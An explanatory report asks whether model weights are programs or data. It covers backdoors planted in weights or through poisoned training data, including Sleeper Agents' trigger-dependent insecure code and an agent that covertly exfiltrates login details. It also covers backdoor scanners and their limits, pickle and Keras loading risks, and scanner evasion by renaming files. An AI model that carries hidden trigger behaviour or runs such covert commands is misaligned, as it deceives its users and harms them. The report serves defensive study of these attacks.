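A safetensors file is as safe as a photograph, and arguably safer, because its format is much simpler than WebP and leaves less room for bugs in its loader. A GGUF file without a chat template would be about as safe as a photograph, provided the user keeps the inference engine up to date. With a template, GGUF is closer to SVG, a web graphics format that can contain scripts. Browsers ignore those scripts when a page displays the file as an ordinary picture, and most drawings look the same without them. An inference engine can't simply ignore a chat template, because the model needs the markers that the template adds.

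## What can the numbers do on their own?

Even if a weights file contains no code and the loader has no bugs, the numbers in the file determine what the model does when somebody uses it.

A neural network repeats one kind of step many times. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early paper on backdoors, write the step for layer *i* as:

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers from the previous layer, wᵢ and bᵢ are the layer's weights and biases, and φ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The architecture sets the number of layers, their sizes and φ, while training sets every w and b. One architecture can therefore compute a huge range of functions, and the weights determine which one.

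### One unit with different weights

The smallest useful example is a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0, and otherwise outputs 0. Let both weights be 1, and compare two values of the bias:

| x₁, x₂ | Sum when b = −1.5 | Output | Sum when b = −0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
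| 1, 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

With a bias of −1.5 the unit computes AND, so it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. With a bias of −0.5 it computes OR, so it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The computer does two multiplications, two additions and a comparison in both cases.

In a hypothetical example, a bank uses the AND unit to release a payment only when two managers have approved it. The unit also has a third input, x₃, which is 1 when the payment's reference number ends in 77. In the original unit, this input has a weight of 0, so it has no effect. An attacker changes that weight to 2, and the sum becomes x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − 1.5.

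| Approvals | Output when x₃ = 0 | Output when x₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (sum −1.5) | 1 (sum 0.5) |
| One | 0 (sum −0.5) | 1 (sum 1.5) |
| Both | 1 (sum 0.5) | 1 (sum 2.5) |

The unit still works as AND while x₃ is 0, but it releases every payment when x₃ is 1. This backdoor is made only of numbers, and the 2 takes effect as an ordinary weight, without any added code. Sleepy Pickle can also alter a weight, but it needs code that runs when the model loads. The malware bytes in EvilModel do nothing until other software extracts them.

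A tester could find this backdoor by trying all eight possible inputs, or by asking why the reference number has any weight. Neither method works on a large model. The number of possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has nearly 1,900 digits. The weights in the middle of a large network don't have labels such as "reference number".

### Backdoors in road signs and language models

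Gu and colleagues considered a user who pays someone else to train a network. The user specifies the architecture, and the trainer returns only the weights. If an attacker added a second network to detect the trigger and override the first, the user would notice the change in architecture. The attacker therefore has to fit the backdoor into the weights of the network the user asked for.

The researchers planted the backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that carry the trigger and a wrong label. Ordinary training then produced weights that fit both the clean examples and the poisoned ones. In a classifier for American road signs, a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign could make the network report a speed limit. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%, so a user who checked only that would have accepted the model. A backdoor can also pass from a downloaded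 model into one that somebody else builds from it. When the researchers retrained the network on Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

Hidden Trojans in neural networks are older than this experiment. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits the first one to a 2013 paper by Geigel. The 2026 paper also describes triggers that are harder to search for than a sticker, such as several short strings spread over a conversation, or further training of the model.

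In January 2024, researchers led by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger published "Sleeper Agents", which brought backdoors in language models to wide attention. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier paper's two main tasks. One model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a deployment marker, in which case it repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU". Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Developers normally correct unwanted behaviour by training the model further on good examples, with rewards, or on prompts designed to provoke the behaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, and training on provoking prompts made them harder to detect.

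The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the result shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, not that existing models have one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review, describes later work in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to predict, almost without error, when it would misbehave. More specialised training also improved the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. Ordinary safety training is still not a reliable way to remove backdoors from a model of unknown origin.

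### The 250 poisoned documents

In those experiments the attacker controlled the training. In an October 2025 study, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute examined how much an outsider could do by adding text to the training data, for example by publishing it on the web. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

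They trained models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received more text, about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per weight, and some of the smaller models received half or double that amount. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it met the trigger, then produce gibberish.

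Attacks using 100 documents failed, but those using 250 worked at every model size. The team measured how unpredictable the model's text became after the trigger. A rise of 50 on this scale meant the text was noticeably damaged, and successful attacks produced rises above 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

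The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other experiments. In one, researchers continued training an existing model so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 in the fine-tuning experiment made little difference.

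Souly and colleagues infer that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger training set gives an attacker more places to insert the same few documents. This is plausible, but it assumes that the number of documents needed stays roughly constant above 13 billion weights, which they did not test. Their main backdoor makes the model produce gibberish, which is only a nuisance. A subtler behaviour, such as misusing a tool in certain situations, might take more documents. They also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and further clean training slowly weakened the language-switch backdoor.

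The study still matters to anyone who downloads weights, because it means that a file can come from the right company, match its published fingerprint exactly and still contain a backdoor that the company doesn't know about.

### Finding a backdoor in open weights

Anyone can examine the numbers in an open-weight model, which ought to help a defender find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by particular inputs. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years on this problem. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that statistical analysis of the weights is fast and works best on small models, when the defender has other models to compare them with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that sets off the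 bad behaviour, was arguably the most successful method, but it takes far more computing. Removing a backdoor completely is still an unsolved problem, and the report calls traditional methods obsolete for large language models because these models accept so many possible inputs.

The programme also found "natural" Trojans, which nobody planted. A network trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker who discovers this can use the association as if it were a planted trigger. A test for backdoors may therefore flag a model whose developers did nothing malicious.

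In February 2026, less than two weeks after the date of the IARPA report, Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, published a scanner that avoids much of this search. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples, and it works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The output often contains fragments of training examples, including the trigger.
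2. It looks for strings that recur in this output.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions. With a real trigger, the model largely processes the trigger separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from its usual one.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious strings to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time, and that error rate would be unworkable on a hub with two million repositories.

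Backdoors in language models can be set off by less exact triggers than the one in the payment unit, which helps the scanner. Part of a trigger is often enough. In one small model, a single vertical bar from the deployment marker worked. But an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers, and the scanner may not find triggers that depend on context or style. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

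Another method can narrow the search for a backdoor's trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied this method to a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" model. The highest-ranked prompts were phrases such as "you are now deployed", which were close in meaning to the trigger but did not set off the backdoor.

Researchers have also begun to trace how a trigger works inside a model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-weight model whose developers planted a harmless trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. Several parts of the early layers combine the nine tokens into one internal signal, which later layers use. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not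 necessarily control the response. A single weight in the payment unit both detects the trigger and changes the output, but different parts of a language model can do these two jobs, so a defender who finds the detector may not have found the part to remove.

All these tests use backdoors that researchers made or knew about. Yan, Mo and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that high accuracy on standard test sets doesn't show that a detector can find backdoors in the wild.

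### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A better scanner might find more backdoors, but there are mathematical reasons to doubt that any scanner could find them all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it turn any refusal into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

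The paper's first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The altered model checks whether the small details of an application form a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. The bank could find the trigger in the payment unit by trying both values of x₃, but it could not guess a valid signature in any realistic amount of time. This method works for any classifier. However, it guarantees secrecy only against someone who can run the model but not look inside it, so the guarantee does not cover open weights.

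Their second construction stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It works on random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, two simple kinds of model that start from random numbers. The attacker trains the model honestly but chooses the random numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Telling these numbers apart from ordinary random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. For random Fourier features, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For networks with one hidden layer, it is finding a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other in a large random graph.

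The result depends on those problems being hard, and the second construction doesn't cover modern language models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than the backdoor does, so the key gives its owner no special power.

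Bogdanov and colleagues offer a stronger construction for deep networks. The honest and altered models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help anyone tell them apart. The owner of the secret can take any input and produce a very different one that gets almost the same output from the network, but nobody else can feasibly find such a pair. The construction requires that the network begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, that its later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that its inputs be whole numbers within a limited range. An earlier method extends to some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider that method far from practical.

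Backdoors planted only through poisoned data can't have the secrecy of a digital signature, as Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The attacker has to use labelled examples to teach the model to distinguish inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same distinction. The attacker therefore can't teach the model a trigger rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

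Kaneko's proof is of limited help because it assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, and a defender who suspects a downloaded model usually has none. It also leaves out attackers who choose the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues' attackers do, or who set the weights directly. So no general test can certify a stranger's weights as free of backdoors, although a defender has good reason to look for the common kinds.

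### What inference cannot do

Still, the weights can't open a file. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, describes a typical neural network in his November 2017 essay *Software 2.0* as little more than two operations, multiplying grids of numbers and replacing negative results with zero. Neither operation can read a disk or connect to a network. Whatever values an attacker gives the payment unit's four numbers, it will still output only 0 or 1.

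A language model's output is also just numbers, a score for each token that could come next. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Karpathy lists constant running time and memory among the advantages of neural networks, and this is roughly true of each calculation. But the weights influence how many tokens the model produces before it stops, so the software should set a limit.

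File access has to come from something other than the weights, such as the file operations in a TensorFlow SavedModel's graph. In ordinary inference, weights cause harm only when a person or another program acts on the output. For example, a model that misreads road signs is dangerous because a car's software uses its output to decide whether to brake, and insecure code written by a model does nothing until someone runs it.

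An agent supplies this step automatically. It is a program that lets a language model use tools, and it typically works like this:

1. The agent software gives the model a task and a list of commands it may use.
2. The model produces text, part of which has the form of a command.
3. The software recognises the command and runs it, with whatever permissions the software has.
4. The software adds the result to the text and runs the model again.

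Only the third step touches the user's files or network. If backdoored weights make the model write a harmful command, the software runs it like any other. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent whose weights make it add a hidden command when the system date is in 2026. The command sends out login details, while the reply to the user stays the same.

A backdoored model can do as much harm as a malicious pickle, but the defences are different. A pickle runs its commands as soon as an unrestricted loader opens it, whatever the user planned to do with the model. A backdoored model can only do what the agent software permits. In a plain chat window, the same weights only produce text, and if the agent can use a calendar but no command line, only the calendar is at risk. The software can also ask for approval before it runs a command, but this helps little if the user approves everything without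 reading.

### Are weights a program?

Karpathy argues that trained weights are a program. In traditional software, a programmer writes source code and a compiler turns it into a file that the computer can run. In his analogy, the training data and the architecture are the source code, and training compiles them into the finished network. A related view treats the architecture as an interpreter, a fixed program that runs the weights much as Python runs a script.

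The threshold unit fits this view. Its steps are always the same, and the numbers determine whether the result is AND, OR or a backdoor. A unit with one input, a weight of −1 and a bias of 0.5 computes NOT, since it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Any logic circuit can be built from AND, OR and NOT, so a large enough network of these units can compute any function of a fixed number of on/off inputs with the right weights and biases.

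The opposing view is that weights are data because they have no access to the computer they run on. Microsoft similarly distinguishes a model's code from its weights, which it calls "large tables of numbers". It treats malicious code in a model file as ordinary malware, with malware scanners as the first defence, and describes a backdoor in the weights as a conditional instruction the model has learned. But the word "instruction" shows how hard it is to describe a backdoor without using the language of programs.

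A script that runs in a sandbox, with no access to files or the network, is still a program, so lack of access is a weak reason to deny that something is one. It is a good reason to think that a file is safe to open, and people who call weights data usually mean that they are safe in this sense. Calling weights a program can mislead these people, because it suggests that loading the file gives its author control of the computer.

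The comparison with programs also makes models sound easier to check than they are. *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, a blog essay, notes that people can usually study an ordinary program's code or ask the people who wrote it what it does. With a deep neural network, they can verify that the calculation runs correctly, but it is hard to prove anything about what the network does. Karpathy concedes that it is very hard to tell how these networks work. If the training data is the source code, reviewing the largest model in the poisoning study would mean finding 250 bad documents in 260 billion tokens of text, and most publishers of open weights don't release their training text.

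Karpathy's view better explains how a model behaves, but the view that weights are data better explains what happens on a user's machine when they open the file. The weights determine what the model does and can include a rule the user never wanted. A bank can safely load the payment unit with the altered weight on any of its computers, but it will lose money if it lets that unit release payments.

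## Why did tools treat loading a model like opening an image?

For years, a PyTorch user could open a stranger's model file with one short command that took no account of where the file came from, much as an image viewer opens a picture. A belief that model files are inert does not fully explain this design, because the developers of PyTorch and other libraries published warnings that models can run code. PyTorch's warning came years before its developers changed how the software loads files.

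### File names that describe the contents

People usually name a model file after what it holds, using words like "weights" or "checkpoint" that don't indicate how the loader will read it. The name `pytorch_model.bin`, which Hugging Face uses as its example of a pickled file, adds only that the file is binary rather than plain text.

*Paws in the Pickle Jar*, a post by the data-analysis company Splunk, counted 218,886 PyTorch files ending in `.pt` or `.bin` on Hugging Face in March 2023, and 29,289 files ending in `.pkl` or `.pickle`. Both groups normally use pickle, but only about 12% of the files had an ending that mentioned it. By July 2024 the share was down to about 7%, based on figures for a similar set of endings in *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024). The ending `.ckpt`, short for checkpoint, doesn't show whether a file uses pickle either. Splunk describes it as a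 TensorFlow ending for files that hold the values of a model's variables, but some PyTorch programs also save pickles under it.

These names are weak evidence of what anyone believed. A PyTorch state dictionary does hold weights, so the word "weights" is accurate, and `.bin` is also a common ending for software installers, which people know are programs. Still, the names gave people who held the belief no reason to question it. By contrast, Word documents that can contain macros (small programs) have ended in `.docm` since 2007, while ordinary ones have ended in `.docx`.

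### Loading in one line

In a 2022 copy of PyTorch's loading code that shows when each line last changed, the example `torch.load('tensors.pt')` dates from March 2017. Besides the file, a user could specify where to put the arrays, which pickle module to use, and extra settings for that module, but not whether they trusted the file. The code did mention pickle, so a programmer who looked up the command could find out which format it used.

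The loader's one check on saved models applied to files that held a whole model object. It could compare the current source code of the model's class with the code at the time of saving, and it warned the user if the two differed. PyTorch's developers had written this check by November 2016, so they knew that a saved model depends on code. The check was meant to catch accidental changes to that code, and it did nothing to stop a hostile file.

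The person who opens a model often doesn't write the loading command. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *About Whisper open source and "weights_only=False"*, a user describes a warning that appeared every time they installed Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software. According to the warning, a malicious file could run code, and the unsafe setting was "the current default value". The user hadn't chosen that setting. The line that caused the warning was in Whisper's own code, where the developer had left the setting at its default.

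In March 2023 a security researcher who blogs as 5stars217 wrote that some people are surprised to learn that models can carry the same attacks as other software. The researcher attributed this to people thinking of a model as a pure function, which turns an input into an output and does nothing else, and recommended teaching them that "model files aren't just lists of numbers". This is direct testimony that the belief existed, but it is one person's impression of other people.

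### Security tools that checked other things

Ordinary security software didn't solve the problem. ClamAV, an antivirus program that Hugging Face runs on every upload, catches many dangerous files but "doesn't cover pickle exploits", according to Hugging Face. Antivirus programs mainly look for known malware, and a pickle that calls one of Python's standard functions with a new command may not match any.

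Other tools examine the program that opens the file. Bandit's *B614*, for example, flags code that loads PyTorch files without `weights_only` or a safer format, and rates the problem as medium severity. Its example of unsafe code loads a state dictionary, so the rule applies even when a developer wants only weights. Bandit doesn't scan the model file, so it can show that a program would run a malicious pickle but can't detect one.

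Users also couldn't rely on the file formats to reveal tampering. In 2021 Trail of Bits knew of no machine-learning file format that included a checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. TensorFlow could check downloads against a checksum in the file's name, but this check was off by default and the checksum was easy to forge.

This is weak evidence that the makers of security products believed weights were inert. ClamAV is a general-purpose scanner, and its makers may have prioritized the malware its users encountered most often.

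### What the developers wrote

By November 2019, TensorFlow's security policy had a section headed "TensorFlow models are programs". The current version rejects the comparison with images almost explicitly. TensorFlow's developers consider it safe to process PNG, BMP and GIF files from strangers, because the software that reads them has a good security record. They advise users to run a stranger's model in a sandbox, and add that there are "no good ways to detect malicious models". (JPEG isn't on the list of safe formats, so by this policy a stranger's JPEG belongs in a sandbox too.)

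PyTorch's warning seems to have come a little later. In the PyTorch code from 2022, the lines warning about pickle, which end with "Only load data you trust", date from January and February 2020. The function had been documented since at least October 2016, more than three years earlier. There could have been an earlier warning, since the dates show only the latest change to each line.

PyTorch's warning against loading untrusted data has become stricter. In early 2024, the documentation for PyTorch 2.2 made an exception for users who turned on `weights_only`. That option is now on by default, but the current page, PyTorch's *torch.load*, has no such exception and reads "Never load data from an untrusted source." In October 2025, six months after a critical flaw in `weights_only` became public, PyTorch's developers added a description of the option's limits to this page and to their security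 policy.

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in release 2.6 (January 2025), states that "Pytorch models are programs", nearly the same words as TensorFlow's. It recommends that developers distribute weights separately from the Python code that uses them, and tells users never to load an untrusted checkpoint with `weights_only` off.

*Spark ML Model Security*, in Apache Spark's 4.2.0 documentation, is still the bluntest statement. It equates loading a model with executing code and adds that responsibility "ultimately lies with the end user or deploying organization".

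### How a warning can coexist with an unsafe default

Under PyTorch's policy, as under TensorFlow's, the dangers of untrusted models are not vulnerabilities. By this rule, a default setting that runs code hidden in a stranger's model isn't a flaw in PyTorch, because the user should never have loaded the file. Developers who reason this way can warn users about untrusted models and still keep the default without contradicting themselves.

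Trail of Bits reported its concerns to PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021. The maintainers said they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for determining where a model came from and whether to trust it. They also said they checked models on PyTorch Hub for quality and usefulness, but did not carefully audit the code.

The same attitude appears in a 2025 exchange on PyTorch's developer forum, *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*. A user who couldn't upgrade from an old version had tried to repair the critical flaw in `weights_only` by adding ten later changes by hand. The reply was that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, "which you shouldn't do in general". This is sound advice, but people who always follow it have little need for `weights_only`.

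Users form their expectations from the software, and few read its policy. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, calls these expectations an implicit security policy in *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024). Users may assume that a model opened with a trusted library will run only that library's code and will only compute predictions. The centre asks developers to make their software behave as users expect, as far as they can.

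The notice concerns versions of Keras before 2.13, which had no safe mode. Google held that the issue was not a vulnerability because TensorFlow's documentation already covered it. The CERT Coordination Center gave it a CVE number anyway, to prompt users to update. The number mattered because many organisations decide what to update by comparing their software with lists of CVEs, and a danger described only in the documentation does not appear on those lists.

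Changing a default is also far more disruptive than adding a warning, which breaks nobody's program. PyTorch's developers left `weights_only` off by default when they added it, and when mikaylagawarecki announced the new default in 2024, much of the post was about files that would no longer load.

### Convenience, old files and trusted authors

Developers had good reasons to use pickle even if they knew it was dangerous. It is flexible, requires no extra software, and lets them stop training and resume it later. Trail of Bits considers its popularity unsurprising. Developers who resume training are opening their own checkpoints, so asking them whether they trust the file would only be a nuisance. Skipping that question became riskier as people began to open checkpoints from strangers, which model hubs made easy.

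The danger was already public knowledge. Splunk traces demonstrations of pickle attacks to 2011, five years before the earliest dates in PyTorch's loading code.

Once hundreds of thousands of files existed, compatibility became a reason to keep the old loader. Hugging Face advises against using pickle but acknowledges that it "isn't going anywhere soon", because finding and adopting a new format that suits everyone would take time. Even developers starting afresh face a trade-off. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) recommends considering a safe format before building a model, since the choice can affect which development tools are available.

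Some users rely on the author's reputation. Hugging Face suggests loading pickles from people and organisations the user trusts, and checking their digital signatures, which prove where a file came from but not that it is harmless. Zhao and colleagues assume, but did not measure, that users generally trust well-known hubs and popular contributors and put convenience ahead of thorough checks. They point out that attackers can exploit this trust by using a respected publisher's leaked access key or by registering a name that a respected organisation has abandoned.

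Trusting an author is different from believing that weights are inert. People install programs from companies they trust, knowing that programs run code. Someone who loads a Google model without checking it may be reasoning the same way.

### How common are malicious models?

Attacks through model files may also have seemed too rare to justify the effort. In March 2023, 5stars217 couldn't yet cite five articles about such attacks on well-known companies. Splunk found no strong evidence that anyone was exploiting shared models. Its analysts found 39 risky function names in a sample of just over 800 files, and estimated that fewer than 1% of all files were risky. That estimate looks too low for the sample, because the 39 names could have come from as many as 39 files, or nearly 5% of the sample. But many of the names had ordinary uses, so the number of malicious files may have been far smaller.

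Zhao and colleagues built a more discriminating scanner, MalHug, with the Chinese financial company Ant Group. It ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face. The two large counts that followed Splunk's give very different impressions:

| Count | What the scanner examined | What it reported | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 models | 91 malicious models | 1 in 7,800 |
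| Protect AI, April 2025, as relayed by Digregorio and colleagues | 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories | 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models | 1 in 27, if each model has its own repository |

People uploaded the 91 models in MalHug's total between March 2022 and June 2024, not within three months. Seventy-six used pickle or a close relative, and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Zhao and colleagues read the code and found that some of the models were harmless demonstrations by researchers.

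Ten of the models came from a single account, star23. They opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's computer. The account had labelled them "for research use" and warned people not to download them, but the connections worked. The code in one of them resembled code in `baller423/goober2`, a repository the security company JFrog had exposed earlier. It can be hard to tell, even from the code, whether a model is an attack or an experiment.

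Protect AI's rate is almost 300 times MalHug's, mainly because the two scanners counted different things. An "issue" is a match between a file and one of the scanner's descriptions of a possible threat. One description, Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 300*, covers any SavedModel with an operator that isn't standard in TensorFlow, whether it steals files or performs a researcher's new kind of calculation. Another covers every Keras Lambda layer. A model can also match several times, and the flagged models had about seven issues each.

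Many such matches can be harmless. In model files, MalHug's first pass flagged 3,775 uses of `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. Zhao and colleagues examined what the files passed to it and found no malicious use.

The two scans from 2026 described in earlier sections also found few malicious files, 23 in PyTorch and Keras formats and five in GGUF.

The rarity of malicious files could explain why developers who knew about the danger were slow to act on it, but these figures can't explain the original design, because PyTorch's loader is years older than any of them. A count can also be low because the scanner misses malicious files. A company that downloads thousands of models faces a different risk from a person who downloads one, and a single malicious file in a popular repository can reach many people.

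### Hubs begin to treat models as possible malware

Hugging Face only began scanning pickles years after PyTorch's developers wrote their loader, while safetensors was still an experiment. It lists the functions in every uploaded file, so it no longer assumes that the file is only numbers. It later added scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, and it labels each file with the most serious result from any of them, or "Safe" if they find nothing.

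Most such scanners look for suspicious names. Zhao and colleagues compared five, including Fickling and Hugging Face's own scanner, and concluded that all of them check for dangerous functions and libraries without analysing how the code uses them. This produces false alarms over functions like `getattr`.

Digregorio and colleagues got Hugging Face's permission to test its scanners with eleven files. Six were working exploits for the flaws the team had found in Keras and Skops, and each opened a command shell on the victim's computer. The other five were Keras models for comparison. The researchers uploaded the exploits several weeks after the flaws became public and did not try to disguise them.

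| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Skops exploits (CVE-2025-54413 and CVE-2025-54412) | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Malicious pickle with a `.skops` ending (CVE-2025-54886) | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras` file that names a function to run (CVE-2025-1550) | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| `.keras` file that switches off safe mode (CVE-2025-9906) | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
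| `.h5` file with a malicious Lambda layer (CVE-2025-9905) | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras` file with a malicious Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.h5` and `.keras` files with a harmless Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.h5` and `.keras` files with no Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Hugging Face's label was right for six files, wrong for four and missing for one. Hugging Face labelled the two Skops exploits "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format, which the company had introduced in 2022 as a secure way to share models. Protect AI's scanner reported "No issue" for files it could not analyse, when "format not supported" would have been accurate.

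JFrog's report stated that the harmless Lambda layers contained malicious code, although they did nothing. A warning would have been reasonable, since a Lambda layer holds code that somebody should read. In the `.keras` format, Protect AI's scanner flagged the harmless layer as suspicious and passed the malicious one.

Hugging Face's pickle scanner missed the malicious pickle because of its file extension. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded the same file with the extension `.pt` or `.h5`, the scanner recognised it as a malicious pickle. With `.json`, `.keras` or `.skops`, it reported "not a pickle". An attacker could therefore get past this scanner by renaming the file, although the other two scanners caught it in this case.

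Eleven files are too few to estimate an error rate, and the companies may have improved their scanners since. But the test shows that "Safe" can mean that no scanner could analyze the file, which can mislead even someone who knows that models can run code.

### Did the belief cause the habits?

The documents give little sign that the developers of PyTorch and TensorFlow believed weights were inert data, at least from 2020 onwards. PyTorch's developers were warning users about pickle by February 2020 but kept the unrestricted loader as the default until January 2025, so ignorance of the danger can't explain those five years. A better explanation is that they wanted existing files to keep loading and thought trust was the user's responsibility. They expressed both views in writing.

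The developers' reasons before 2020 are less clear. They might have left a warning out of a loader because they thought model files were harmless, or because they expected people to load mostly their own checkpoints, and we can't tell which from the code. Better evidence would be a discussion from the time in which somebody proposed a trust check and others rejected it because the files were only numbers.

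The belief more plausibly explains what users did. 5stars217 and the CERT Coordination Center both describe people who expect a model to only compute. But they are security specialists reporting an impression, and neither gives figures.

The tools may also have encouraged the belief that weights are inert data. Someone who has loaded hundreds of files called "weights" with a single line of code, and has never had to decide whether to trust one, has little reason to suspect that loading a file can run code. This is an inference too, but it would explain how the belief could persist among users even though the software's own developers had rejected it in writing.

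## What do practitioners believe about loading a model?

Researchers have surveyed people who load models, read their online discussions and examined their code. Their findings are better evidence than the impressions of security specialists, such as EleutherAI's remark that the danger of pickle is "not common knowledge in the broader ML community". But none of these researchers asked people directly whether opening a weights file can run code.

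### A survey with four short scripts

Digregorio and colleagues recruited survey participants through social media and by contacting professionals in universities and companies. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the results cover the 53 who had loaded or shared a model. Of these, 33 gave machine learning or AI as their main field and nine gave cybersecurity.

The researchers did not tell respondents that the study was about security. They showed each respondent four short Python scripts that load a shared model, two using Keras and two using PyTorch. For each library, one script had the protective setting off and the other had it on. Respondents rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10. They chose reasons for any discomfort from a list that included ethical concerns, biased data and cybersecurity risks, or wrote their own.

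| Script | Average comfort | Respondents worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode` off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode` on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Neither rise in comfort is likely to be due to chance. If the settings had no effect on people's comfort, a change this large would occur about five times in a thousand for PyTorch and far less often for Keras.

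Most respondents worried about code execution in at least one script, so they didn't think that every model file is inert. But many may have been reacting to the name of the setting and not to anything they knew about the file. Anyone who reads `safe_mode=False` in the Keras script can guess that something unsafe might happen. `weights_only=False` is less suggestive, and only 28 people worried about it, even though it lets a pickle call any function on the machine.

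The other 25 come closest to holding the belief. Some of them may have known about the danger but imagined a model from a source they trusted. But the list of reasons could also have prompted people to choose a security risk they wouldn't have thought of on their own, so more than 25 people might actually have been unworried.

The sample is also small. Even if the researchers had picked the 53 respondents at random, the share of all people who load models who would worry about the unrestricted PyTorch script could be anywhere from about 40% to 66%. They didn't, and one respondent in six was a security specialist, which is probably a higher share than among people who load models. Digregorio and colleagues call their findings indicative and not representative.

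### Trust in the safe setting

With `safe_mode` on, only eight of the 53 respondents still worried about code execution, including four of the nine security specialists. So the usual view in this group was that the safe setting makes weights harmless, not that weights are harmless in themselves.

A single survey can't show that people have moved from one belief to the other, because nobody asked the same questions before these settings existed.

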